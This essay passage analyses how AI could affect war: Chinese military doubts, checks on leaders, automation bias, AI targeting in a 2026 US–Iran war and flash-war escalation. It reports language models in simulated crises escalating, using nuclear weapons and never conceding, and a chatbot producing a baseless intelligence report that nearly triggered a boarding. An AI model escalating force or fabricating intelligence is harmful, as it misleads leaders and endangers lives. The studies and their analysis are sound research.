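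Experts outside the newspaper have expressed doubts too. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. The writers worried about poor military data, weak testing, insecure networks and untrustworthy systems that might start or escalate wars or fire on their own side. Only 20 of the 59 articles were by PLA-affiliated authors. Criticising the armed forces can damage a career in China, so the writers may have stronger doubts than they published. But Bresnick counted recommendations for improvement as admissions of weakness, which could exaggerate the doubts.

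Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found little about escalation in writings from January 2024 to July 2025. PLA authors may have lost interest in the danger or moved their discussion of it into classified journals. Wang and colleagues also used different sources, relying heavily on technical journals, where an engineer writing about sonar has little reason to discuss how wars spread.

These studies are evidence against the idea that the whole PLA is naively confident in AI, but they can't show what Xi believes or whether anyone has told him about the doubts.

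### Why the party might refuse to delegate

A party that fears disloyal generals could fear autonomous machines even more. It controls officers through promotions, political training and the threat of prison, none of which works on software. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College, cited by Wang and colleagues, emphasises that an AI model can't take responsibility for its actions and that the PLA therefore needs clear lines of human accountability. Kania (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs*, expected the PLA to use AI differently from the American armed forces, partly because of its strategic culture and organisation.

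The party would also have to trust its software suppliers. PLA researchers already worry about hidden backdoors in AI systems, and the party's distrust extends beyond soldiers. The October expulsions included Jin Zhuanglong, a former minister of industry and information technology, according to Business Today's *China's Communist Party expels 33 senior officials*.

Distrust may therefore lead the party to accept some kinds of military AI and reject others. Probasco and colleagues note that decision aids can centralise command, and they found a PLA request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. A suspicious leader would welcome a tool that let headquarters direct units that once depended on a colonel's judgment, but he would have more reason to resist software that let a distant drone choose its own targets.

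War would strain this arrangement because the enemy would attack the links between headquarters and its forces. A unit that lost contact could wait for orders, let its officer decide or let its machines decide. If the party had spent years discouraging officers from acting on their own, the unit might have to either wait or give its machines the autonomy that the party had wanted to avoid.

### From talk to dependence

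The PLA's purchases are better evidence of its intent to use AI than articles discussing the technology, because purchases cost money. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA issued to companies in 2023 and 2024. Some sought software that would use news, social media and business data to forecast unrest and political tensions. At least one sought help for commanders in planning responses to "major international and domestic events". Such tools could influence judgments about whether to fight, as well as how to fight.

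But most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests the projects were experiments. The requests also don't show that any company delivered a working product. The collection leaves out classified documents. The individual requests are no longer online and the researchers withhold references to them, so others can't easily check the researchers' interpretation.

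The strongest evidence that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses AI comes from supply management. Army, navy and air force units have all reported using it to manage warehouses, according to Wang and colleagues. For speeding up combat decisions and coordinating groups of machines, the researchers found only concepts in PLA publications and no concrete applications. Secrecy may explain part of the difference, since an army can publicize how it runs its warehouses without helping its enemies. Nouwens doubts that outsiders can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI.

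The PLA could use AI widely without becoming overdependent if it tested its systems well and its officers could work without them. Warning signs would include cutting the staff who plan by hand, dropping manual planning from officers' courses, or relying on decision aids that no independent team had tested against deception. Exercises would provide especially useful evidence. A headquarters that could no longer produce a plan after umpires cut the network would be dependent on its software. Dependence would be unlikely if commanders often overruled the software and kept their jobs.

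Dependence on AI among China's leaders would be harder to detect, because an observer would need to know whether Xi sees AI forecasts, who selects them, and whether anyone has shown him one that predicted defeat.

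## Whether weaker domestic limits make governments more likely to fight

Under the unchecked-ruler route, leaders should start more wars when fewer people can stop them. Researchers can test this prediction on past disputes that didn't involve AI, because some leaders have always been easier to stop than others. Those disputes give the prediction some support, mainly for one kind of dictator. They provide much less evidence about whether a ruler already in power would become more warlike if AI removed the people around him.

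### What holds leaders back

In a dictatorship, the people most able to remove a leader are usually his own colleagues. Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted 303 dictators who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, and insiders had overthrown 205 of them. Colleagues can deter a leader from starting a war if he expects them to punish him for losing it. But ministers who want to depose him have to find out who agrees with them before he learns of their plans. AI could search their messages for signs of a plot, such as new late-night meetings, and alert him.

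Voters can remove a leader peacefully, and protesters can make it politically harder to continue a war. Both need to know how the war is going and to find other people who object to it. Censorship software could hide reports of losses, and surveillance could identify the organisers of an anti-war march. These tools would matter most where voters still had real power, because a dictator who has already jailed the opposition has less to gain from them.

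Soldiers' deaths also limit leaders. Mueller (1973), in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion*, estimated that American support for the Korean and Vietnam wars fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties rose tenfold. At that rate, a rise from 100 to 10,000 casualties would reduce support by about 30 points. A government that gave its army's most dangerous jobs to machines might avoid much of this loss, at least until the enemy struck its cities. But casualties also accumulate over time, so some of the loss may be due to weariness with a long war, which machines would not prevent.

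Low risk to soldiers can also weaken a legislature's control over war. In 2011 President Barack Obama kept American forces in the air war over Libya beyond the 60 days that the War Powers Resolution normally allows without Congress's approval. His administration argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities", partly because it involved no ground troops and little danger to Americans. Most of the aircraft had pilots, but a president with a largely unmanned army could make the same argument about a much bigger war.

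The last limit is money. *Borrowing Support for War* (Flores-Macías and Kreps, 2017) found in survey experiments in the United States and Britain that people were less willing to support a war paid for with a new tax than one paid for by borrowing. AI could weaken this limit if cheap drones replaced expensive aircraft, or if a government could tax a few AI companies instead of most households. But governments have long hidden the cost of wars by borrowing, so AI may make little difference.

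### Public support for unmanned force

Drones already let a government use force without risking its own troops. A 2015 Pew Research Center poll found that 58% of Americans approved of drone strikes against extremists in countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. But we can't tell from the poll how much of that approval was for using drones and how much was for killing extremists.

Experiments can isolate how the kind of force used affects public support for a military operation. Researchers write several versions of a news story about a planned operation, changing only the kind of force, and show each person one version at random. Any difference in support beyond chance then comes from the kind of force. In a series of such experiments for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), Walsh and Schulzke found that Americans were more willing to support drone operations than operations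 that put ground troops at risk.

That comparison changes more than whether a human is present, because a ground operation also suggests a longer commitment. Comparing drones with piloted bombers better isolates the effect of removing the pilot, but that effect should be smaller, since few pilots die in strikes on enemies without air defences. Small effects are hard to measure because, with 500 people reading each version, chance alone can produce a gap of six percentage points.

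The scenarios also describe an enemy that can do little to retaliate. People who approve of a strike on a militant camp may feel differently about sending robots against an army with missiles. A few points of extra support would change a president's decision only if public opinion had been holding him back.

The United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018, in places where it was unwilling to send an army. It probably used force there more often than it would have without drones. Yet the strikes did not lead to a war between the two countries. Lower risk to soldiers could therefore lead to many more small attacks without more large wars.

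### Dictators who answer to nobody

The most relevant research compares types of dictatorship. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks argues that some dictators have to answer to insiders who can punish them for foreign policy mistakes, much as voters can punish a president. She sorts dictatorships by whether such insiders exist and whether the regime is civilian or military:

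- In a machine, other civilian leaders can remove a civilian ruler.
- In a junta, other officers can remove a military ruler.
- A boss is a civilian ruler whom nobody can readily remove.
- A strongman is a military ruler whom nobody can readily remove.

Weeks then looked at which governments started militarized disputes, meaning cases where one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. Machines started no more of these disputes than democracies did, while bosses, strongmen and juntas all started more. In a 2016 roundtable with Reiter and colleagues, the political scientist Alexander Downes describes her later book as also finding that bosses and strongmen were more likely than other leaders to lose their wars and to keep power after losing. This fits the unchecked-ruler route well, since a leader who can keep power after a defeat has less reason to avoid one.

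Peceny and Butler (2004) note in *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* that earlier studies, which classified dictatorships differently, found that single-party governments were somewhat more peaceful than others and that personalist governments, which centre on a single ruler, were more prone to conflict.

*Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* (Kim 2016) is the most useful check on Weeks's results. Kim used about 850,000 observations, each recording whether one country started a dispute with another in a given year. He suspected that military governments fight more because they tend to arise in dangerous places, so he accounted for whether the two countries were rivals over territory. He also ran versions that accounted for lasting, unmeasured differences between pairs of countries.

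The table shows some of Kim's estimates, converted into odds relative to a democracy. A figure of 2 means double the odds of starting a dispute, which is close to double the probability because disputes are rare.

| Type of government | Without territorial rivalry | With territorial rivalry | With rivalry and lasting differences between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boss | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Strongman | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
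| Junta | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Machine | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Monarchy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Bosses remain much more likely than democracies to start disputes in every version of the analysis, so the finding about unchecked civilian rulers still holds. The finding that machines are as peaceful as democracies holds less well, because machines start significantly more disputes than democracies once Kim allows for rivalry. Juntas end up no more warlike than machines. Kim got similar results when he counted only disputes in which someone used force, or only international crises.

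These differences between governments are large, but geography matters far more. In the simplest version of the model, the odds of a dispute are about 42 times as high for neighbouring countries as for other pairs. A remote island ruled by a boss may therefore pose less danger to other countries than a democracy with a contested border.

Monarchies don't fit the idea that rulers without voters will fight more. They started the fewest disputes of any regime type, and were about a sixth as likely as bosses to start one. Alex Weisiger, another contributor to the roundtable, points out that the Persian Gulf monarchies don't fit easily into Weeks's categories. Royal families may restrain their kings, or kings who expect to hand power to their sons may be more careful with it.

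The boss result may reflect leaders' character as well as their freedom from limits. Weeks argues that personalist systems tend to select leaders who are unusually willing to use force. A man who killed to gain power, as Saddam Hussein did in Iraq, may start wars partly because of his character and partly because nobody can stop him. If AI removed the limits on a cautious prime minister, his character would stay the same, so the data on bosses could greatly overstate the added danger. But if AI made it easier for one person to seize a state, it might well bring more violent leaders to power.

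Weeks classed China after Mao as mostly a machine, a regime in which civilian elites can restrain the leader. Dan Reiter reasoned in his introduction to the roundtable that this would make China unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan. Xi Jinping has since removed most of his senior generals, and if he has become a boss, a civilian leader whom elites cannot restrain, the same theory predicts more risk. But Kim found that bosses stood out only in disputes about things other than territory. The Taiwan dispute is mainly about territory, so his results are a weak basis for predicting a war there.

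### Soldiers who want war

Officers sometimes push leaders toward war. In Downes's view, Weeks's four types leave out civilian governments that answer to powerful armies, such as imperial Japan and Germany under Wilhelm II. Officers in such countries may threaten to remove a leader who resists their plans for war, or start the fighting without his clear approval. Machines that obeyed the civilian leader would remove this pressure for war, though they would also remove soldiers who might have refused to fight.

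How much soldiers restrain leaders may depend on the soldiers' experience. Kim cites a study by Horowitz and Stam (2014) of more than 2,500 leaders between 1875 and 2004. It found that leaders who had served in the armed forces but never seen combat were the most likely to start armed conflicts.

Fear of a coup could make a ruler more or less likely to fight. Belkin and Schofer argue in *Coup Risk, Counterbalancing, and International Conflict* (2005) that rulers who fear their armies split them into rival forces, and that limited conflict abroad can keep those forces suspicious of one another. If this is right, a ruler whose AI could detect plots reliably would have one less reason to provoke his neighbours. But nobody can observe the risk of a coup directly, so researchers infer it from conditions such as past coups, weak civil society and doubts about a government's legitimacy, any of which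 might cause conflict in other ways.

Rulers also protect themselves by replacing competent officers with loyal ones, banning contact between neighbouring units and allowing little realistic training. Downes notes that these measures make a coup less likely but the army worse at fighting. A ruler who knows this may avoid war. If AI monitored his officers, he could let them train together again, which would improve his army and perhaps make him more confident in using it.

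### War as a distraction

Diversionary war is a war or crisis that leaders start to draw attention away from trouble at home. Citizens who face a foreign enemy may forget their complaints for a while and rally behind the government, which also gains an excuse to call its critics traitors. Leaders who think they will lose power anyway might take this gamble even when they expect to lose the war.

Kim says that Lai and Slater (2006) used this idea to explain why military governments appeared to start more disputes than civilian ones. A dictatorship built around a party has local branches, youth groups and patronage that help it control society. Officers who lack such an organisation are less secure, so they turn to foreign conflict for support. Weeks disagrees because she thinks domestic trouble bad enough to tempt a leader into war is too rare to explain much of the difference. She thinks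 the difference depends on whether insiders can restrain the leader.

Kim's results favour Weeks, since military governments were no more warlike than civilian ones after he allowed for their surroundings. But he did not test diversion, which would require data on how much trouble each leader faced.

Direct tests have often contradicted the theory. In *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders became less likely to start a crisis as their risk of losing office rose. One possible reason is that a defeat is especially dangerous for a leader whose hold on office is already weak. Foreign governments may also see that he is tempted to pick a fight and avoid giving him an excuse.

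Fravel (2005), in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation*, counted 23 Chinese territorial disputes since 1949 and found that China had offered compromises in 17, often when its leaders faced unrest at home. During revolts in Tibet and Xinjiang, for example, they needed neighbours to help keep the borders quiet. Fravel (2010) later examined two supposedly clear cases of leaders using conflict abroad to distract from trouble at home, Argentina's invasion of the Falklands in 1982 and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974, and found little support for that explanation in either.

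This evidence suggests that unrest is a poor general predictor of war, but it doesn't rule out diversionary war. Leaders rarely admit to fighting to distract from problems at home, and a theory that fails on average could still be right about a few desperate governments.

The same government could buy two kinds of AI that, according to these theories, would have opposite effects on its ruler's willingness to fight. AI surveillance gives him more control over society, which should make him more peaceful if Lai and Slater are right. AI that replaces or intimidates his colleagues leaves him less restrained, which should make him more warlike if Weeks is right.

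An invented example shows how the effects might combine. Suppose that in any year there is a 10% chance that a ruler wants a war out of ambition, and a separate 10% chance that unrest tempts him to start one as a distraction. His colleagues block four out of five such wars. Ignoring the rare years when both motives arise, the yearly chance of war is

before AI: (10% + 10%) × 0.2 = 4%

AI ends the unrest, but his colleagues keep their power: 10% × 0.2 = 2%

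AI ends the unrest, and his colleagues can block only one war in five: 10% × 0.8 = 8%

In this example, better policing alone halves the risk of war, but if his colleagues also become less able to block wars, the risk rises to twice its original level. The two effects cancel out if his colleagues can still block six wars in ten. If diversionary wars are as rare as the studies suggest, surveillance can remove less of the risk, and the weakening of his colleagues matters more.

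Security at home could also encourage peace by making concessions less dangerous for leaders. Debs and Goemans (2010), summarised by Kim, found that military dictators and monarchs were more likely than civilian dictators to face prison or death after losing power. Leaders who fear such a fate try harder to stay in office and find it harder to make concessions to a foreign rival. If AI protected a ruler from this threat, he could give up a disputed island without fearing for his life, but he could also refuse every compromise without being punished for it.

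### Governments that abuse their own people

Other researchers have studied whether repression itself is correlated with war. Burke-White (2004), a legal scholar, claimed that since 1990 the states that systematically abused their citizens had also been the most likely to commit aggression. He concluded that promoting human rights abroad could make the United States safer.

*Human Rights Rogues in Interstate Disputes, 1980–2001* (Caprioli and Trumbore, 2006) scores states on ethnic discrimination, discrimination against women, and violations of personal integrity rights, such as torture, killing and political imprisonment. States that scored badly were more likely to become involved in militarized disputes, including violent ones. *Duck of Minerva*, a blog on international politics, notes in *The Constructivist Peace* that the result held after allowing for how democratic a state was.

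A state that is attacked is also involved in a dispute, so involvement alone does not show that a state is aggressive. In *Rogue states and territorial disputes*, Mitchell and Trumbore (2014) look more directly at who starts disputes. They found support in two datasets for the idea that rogue states are more likely to challenge other countries' claims to territory, though such a challenge falls far short of war.

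Sobek, Abouharb and Ingram, in *The Human Rights Peace*, studied pairs of countries instead. They reasoned that a government that respects rights has accepted limits on its behaviour and chosen to settle political disputes without violence, and that it brings this habit to its foreign policy. They found that countries with good human rights records were more peaceful towards each other, whether or not they were democracies.

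Peterson and Graham later found that two governments that both abuse their people can also be peaceful towards each other, which complicates this explanation. The danger may come more from a difference in how two governments treat their people than from repression itself. A rise in repression could then increase the risk of war with a free neighbour but reduce it with a repressive one.

The measures of repression in these studies are also poorly suited to AI. Part of Caprioli and Trumbore's index is discrimination against women, which surveillance need not affect. AI that prevents protests can also reduce visible violence, so a government's score could improve even as its citizens lose more freedom.

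Some kinds of repression may cause war by provoking resistance. *Ethnic Discrimination and Interstate Violence* (Caprioli and Trumbore, 2003) builds on earlier findings that ethnic discrimination can lead to rebellion, and that rebellion often leads to conflict between states, for instance when a neighbour shelters the rebels. Where this happens, police who used AI to prevent the rebellion could also prevent the war. Caprioli and Trumbore examined whether discrimination also leads to international violence in other ways, such as by getting leaders used to solving problems with force.

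### When war causes repression

Danger abroad may make governments both more repressive and more likely to fight. A country that fears invasion builds a large army and gives its central government more power. The government can then use that army against its own people. Kim draws on this theory, which the political scientist Douglas Gibler applied to contested borders. Kim found that military rule was more likely to begin and to last in countries that had territorial rivalries with their neighbors, which supports part of the theory.

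Kim did not find the same pattern for other kinds of dictatorship. Dangerous borders are therefore a good explanation for much of juntas' apparent aggression, but a poor one for bosses'. Such borders could still explain part of the link between war and human rights abuses, since governments at war often jail critics and persecute minorities they suspect of helping the enemy.

A statistical model can't adjust for a threat that nobody recorded. Following the same country as its ruler gains power can reduce this problem. *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* (Wright 2021) measures how personal a dictatorship is each year, separately from the strength of its party or army. A yearly measure suits the argument about AI better than fixed regime types, because software would probably weaken a ruler's colleagues gradually.

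None of the studies described here measures whether AI makes governments start more wars. The research on dictators and human rights uses records that mostly predate modern AI, and the drone experiments measure what people would approve of. A direct test would need data on which governments adopted AI for policing, command or combat, and on the disputes they later started.

Such a test would also need many years. Suppose that 30 governments adopt AI and 30 similar ones don't, and that each would normally start one dispute every ten years. If AI raised the rate by half, researchers would expect 45 disputes in the first group and 30 in the second over a decade. If AI had no effect, a gap of at least 15 in either direction would still occur by chance about one time in sixteen. Full-scale wars are much rarer than disputes, so an effect on them could take far longer to detect. The threat of war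 might itself lead governments to buy AI, so fighting could rise after they bought it even if the software had no effect.

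## How reliance on AI can make a crisis hard to control

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, intelligence staff with US special operations forces used an AI chatbot to analyse a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had gathered to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and saw that it had no basis. The military then called off the operation. This account comes from Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么* (2026), a Chinese article retelling a CNN story that cited four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, so the details remain unconfirmed.

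A crisis like this usually moves from a warning to an assessment, options, a decision, action and the other side's reply. The boarding stopped because somebody had time to reread the report, doubted it, and could judge the evidence without the chatbot. Dependence on AI can remove these protections at different steps.

| Step | What AI may do | What dependence can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Flag signs of an attack in sensor data | Doubt, if staff treat a flag as a fact |
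| Assessment | Identify who is responsible and what they intend | A fallback, if no analyst still reads the original reports |
| Options | Draft and rank plans | Doubt, if leaders see only the top-ranked plans |
| Decision | Predict how the enemy will respond | Time, if everyone expects an answer as fast as the software's |
| Action | Find targets and steer weapons | A fallback, if crews cannot fight, or stop, without the network |
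| Enemy's reply | Respond automatically | Time, if the next exchange begins before leaders understand the last one |

Early errors do the most harm because everyone who acts later works from them. A planner who wrongly believes a ship is carrying nuclear parts can draw up a sensible plan for boarding it.

### Why most alarms would be false

Warning software has the same weakness as police software that searches a large city for a few protest organisers. Suppose that it checks a country's sensors for signs of a surprise attack, and that an attack is under way in one of every 10,000 checks. The software catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet checks. (These numbers, and the variations below, are invented.) In 10,000 checks it would raise about 0.99 true alarms and 99.99 false ones, so the chance that any one alarm is right is

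0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. An officer who knows only that the software is "99% accurate" could easily believe that 99% of its alarms are real. Actual surprise attacks are also much rarer than one in 10,000 checks. At one in ten million, only about one alarm in 100,000 would be right.

The alarm is still useful because it raises the estimated probability of an attack almost 100-fold, which justifies looking for more evidence but not shooting. If a second, equally good and fully independent detector also raised an alarm, the probability of a real attack would rise to about 50%, and a third would raise it to 99%. But two copies of the same software reading the same satellite feed tend to make the same mistakes, so the second alarm may add nothing. A headquarters that replaced its radar analysts with another copy of its software would still appear to have a second check, but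 that check would no longer be independent.

If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in 100 at each check and the false-alarm rate stays at 1%, an alarm is right about half the time. But a nervous enemy also moves troops, jams radars and puts aircraft on alert without meaning to attack. If that raised the false-alarm rate to 10%, an alarm would be right about 9% of the time.

Engineers can measure how often the software raises false alarms on quiet days, but not how many surprise attacks it would catch, because they have almost none to test it on. Paul Scharre, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that AI often performs badly in situations unlike its training data, and that a new surprise attack would be one of them. If the software put the chance of an attack at 70%, its explanation might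 not reflect how it had reached that number. People can also feed a warning system bad data, as KGB officers did with the Soviet RYAN programme.

A person may know something that a warning system doesn't take into account. In 1983 a Soviet system reported five American missiles approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Today's language models could probably produce the same argument because the case is famous, but that gives little reason to expect them to recognize a false alarm unlike any on record.

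### How leaders and staff come to trust AI

Erskine and Miller describe two ways in which existing AI could help lead a country into war. The first is automated self-defence, in which machines act without human approval. For example, drones from two countries might misread each other and open fire, or software might respond to a cyberattack with a counterattack. The second is decision support, in which AI makes predictions or recommendations and a leader decides. This is the more immediate concern because AI already contributes to the intelligence that leaders see. Contractors have also reportedly tested AI for predicting enemy attacks, including those by the Taliban.

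Erskine and Miller think leaders will defer too readily to language models because the models sound human. A president who reads a fluent, balanced recommendation may assume that the machine has weighed the evidence and the ethics, and may feel less responsible for the war that follows. They also argue that these models cannot deliberate or exercise judgment, which other researchers dispute. Their warning applies even if the models can reason well, because it is still dangerous for a president to trust a forecast more than its record justifies.

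Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested this kind of trust in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They had about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this automation bias levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their understanding of a subject. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own ability also affected whether they changed their answers.

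The experiment cannot show whether a one-day AI course would make officers perform worse, because the researchers measured people's experience with AI and did not assign it, and people who have studied AI differ from others in many ways. The participants were also members of the public, with no lives at stake and no commander waiting. A trained radar crew might do better, though it might do worse in an army where overruling the approved software could end a career.

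### Language models in simulated crises

If staff ask a language model for options, it matters whether the model tends to recommend force. Researchers have tested this by having models play national leaders.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models that are now mainly of historical interest: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. In each game, eight copies of one model each ran an invented country for 14 simulated days. They could choose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. Games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis, and each model played ten games from each starting point.

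All five models escalated at times, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. They also tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. The version of GPT-4 without safety training was the most violent, and it sometimes justified its actions with very poor reasons, such as having the weapons and wanting to use them.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. On every turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose its actual move, so it could bluff. Its options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

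At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or made a real concession, and a losing side at most reduced the violence. Threats provoked the other side more often than they made it back down. GPT-5.2 usually held back when a game had no fixed end, but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. The effect of deadlines matters most for a real crisis, because leaders are also likely to believe that they are running out of time.

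The sample is small. If the games were independent, 20 nuclear games out of 21 would be compatible with a true rate from about 76% to almost 100%. Running thousands more games would not remove the weaknesses of role play. The models may have treated the task as a strategy game to win or as a story about a nuclear crisis, and such stories seldom end with one side giving up territory. Payne also did not test human players in the same scenario, so the 95% figure does not show that models are more reckless than people.

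*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how national security experts and language models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but differed significantly on particular actions. The models' choices also changed little when the instructions gave the players different characters, even pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A government that used such a model to predict what a particular foreign leader would do could get a forecast of what an average leader would do.

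These simulations put a model in charge, whereas a government is more likely to use one as an adviser. A leader could reject its advice, or ask leading questions until it gave the answer he wanted. So the experiments are a good reason to test a model before using it in a crisis, but they are weak evidence of how often its advice would start a war.

### AI in the war with Iran

The United States used AI on a large scale in its 2026 war with Iran. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, said AI tools helped his staff sort through huge amounts of data in seconds, and that humans always made the final decision about what to hit. The Washington Post reported that month that the military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which incorporated Claude, to suggest hundreds of targets, give their coordinates and rank them. US forces said they hit more than 1,000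 targets in the first 24 hours.

That is one target every 86 seconds. Many people can check targets at once, and planners usually prepare lists long before a war starts, so the number of strikes doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed them. Better evidence would be how often staff rejected a suggestion and how long they took to decide.

Suppose software suggests 1,000 targets, 50 of which are mistakes, and a human makes the final decision on each one. If reviewers have half an hour for each target and catch 80% of the mistakes, 10 get through. If they have one minute and catch 20%, 40 get through.

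On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards. Iranian officials said that more than 150 people died, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible, and that they had used outdated data that showed the school building as part of the base.

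This finding does not attribute the strike to AI. An old record can cause errors with a paper map as easily as with software. AI could make such an error more dangerous by passing the record along so quickly that nobody compares it with a recent photograph, but the reported findings do not show that this happened in Minab.

The war so far indicates that AI has become an ordinary part of choosing targets in a major American campaign. It is still unclear whether AI made the fighting harder to limit or end. If CNN's sources were right, the cargo ship incident is better evidence of how AI could widen a war, because the mistake nearly brought American forces into a confrontation with a third country.

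### Fighting faster than people can follow

Scharre worries most about the speed of combat once shooting starts. He describes a possible tipping point, sometimes called a "battlefield singularity", at which combat becomes too fast for people to take part in decisions. Thousands of drones on each side would find targets and respond to one another. Commanders, like coaches beside a football pitch, could change the general instructions but could not step in as events unfolded.

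Scharre expects the shift from human to machine control of weapons to take decades. Since the 1980s, warships have had air defences that can fire by themselves, but crews have rarely used them that way in combat, and most of the drones in Ukraine still have human pilots. American officers generally want to keep people in control. Scharre thinks competition could change their minds, because an enemy whose machines decide faster may win even if their decisions are worse. Each side would then speed up because it feared the other would, even if neither wanted to.

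Financial markets offer a small-scale precedent. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. Scharre fears a "flash war", in which two sides' machines escalate just as quickly, and he points out that a war has no exchange to pause it.

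Whether a conflict between automated forces escalates depends on how strongly each side responds, while the speed of the responses determines how long people have to intervene. Suppose that two automated forces answer every attack with one that is 20% stronger, and that each response takes one second. After ten responses, the attacks are more than six times as strong as at the start (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), and nobody has had time to intervene. If each response is instead 20% weaker, the attacks shrink to about a tenth of their original strength (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11) in the same ten seconds. People who responded once a day, each time with an attack 20% stronger, would reach the same dangerous level as the first pair of automated forces, but they would have ten days to change how they respond.

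Ships and missiles also take time to arrive, and launchers run out of ammunition, so a war at sea would contain many pauses even if nobody planned them. Cyberattacks have far fewer such limits, and Scharre expects AI to spread fastest and most dangerously in cyberwarfare. Software that responds to an intrusion by shutting down the attacker's power grid could do so before either government knew that anything had happened.

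A government can build some limits into its own machines without waiting for an enemy to do the same. It could make drones return home after an hour, limit how many targets they may attack, or require a person to approve any attack across a border. But if drones fly home whenever they lose contact with headquarters, an enemy can defeat them by jamming their radios. If they keep fighting instead, a leader who agrees to a ceasefire may be unable to stop them. Flying home is the safer setting, and an army could choose it more easily if it had kept enough trained crews to fight without the machines. This is one reason to keep those crews even when the software works.

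*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes a wargame by the research organisation RAND that gives Scharre's argument some support. The players used a mix of crewed and autonomous forces in a future conflict in Asia, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. One game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is.

### How AI could calm a crisis

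Other wargames suggest the opposite. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg gave groups of national security professionals the same crisis but varied whether the enemy shot down a drone or a crewed aircraft. Groups that had lost only a drone responded with less force. Players were also more willing to send a drone than a crewed aircraft, much as the United States was in Pakistan.

In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump prepared a military response but called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Calling it off would probably have been harder if Iran had killed an American crew.

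But the restraint in these cases came from people who had time to notice that nobody had died. Leaders can still choose restraint when a drone is remotely piloted, but not when a swarm returns fire by itself. Lin-Greenberg and RAND therefore do not really contradict each other, because using uncrewed aircraft may calm a crisis even if letting machines decide whether to retaliate may make it worse.

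AI could also give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile warning leaves 20 minutes to respond, and analysts need 12 of them to work out what the sensors show, so leaders have eight minutes to decide. If AI cuts the analysis to two minutes, leaders have 18, which is long enough to call the other side. The gain disappears if commanders treat the faster analysis as a reason to decide faster, or if the enemy's weapons also become faster. If an attack would arrive in eight minutes, leaders would have only six to decide, even with AI.

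Software could help in a crisis because it doesn't get tired or fear for its family. A frightened adviser may see every radar contact as an attack, and a model could list innocent explanations he had forgotten. But Payne's results give reason to doubt that models will always advise restraint, especially under a deadline. Staff could test this in advance by giving a model records of past false alarms, with the names and dates changed, and counting how often it advises waiting.

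Better intelligence can also make surprise attacks harder. Scharre writes that American agencies watched Russia prepare to invade Ukraine and shared what they saw with European governments. He adds that drones over the front now make it hard for either side to gather troops for an assault without being seen. Attackers who cannot expect surprise have less reason to strike first. But Russia still invaded, so being watched did not deter a leader who had misjudged how the war would go.

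Scharre also sees reasons AI could make wars more likely. Governments can count each other's tanks and ships, but they cannot easily tell whose software is better without fighting, so two countries might each believe they would win. For a misinformed ruler, this misjudgment may be a greater danger than a flash war, because it does not require a machine to act on its own.

### What the United States and China have agreed

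In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* compares that promise with a broader one that Trump and Xi apparently made when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026.

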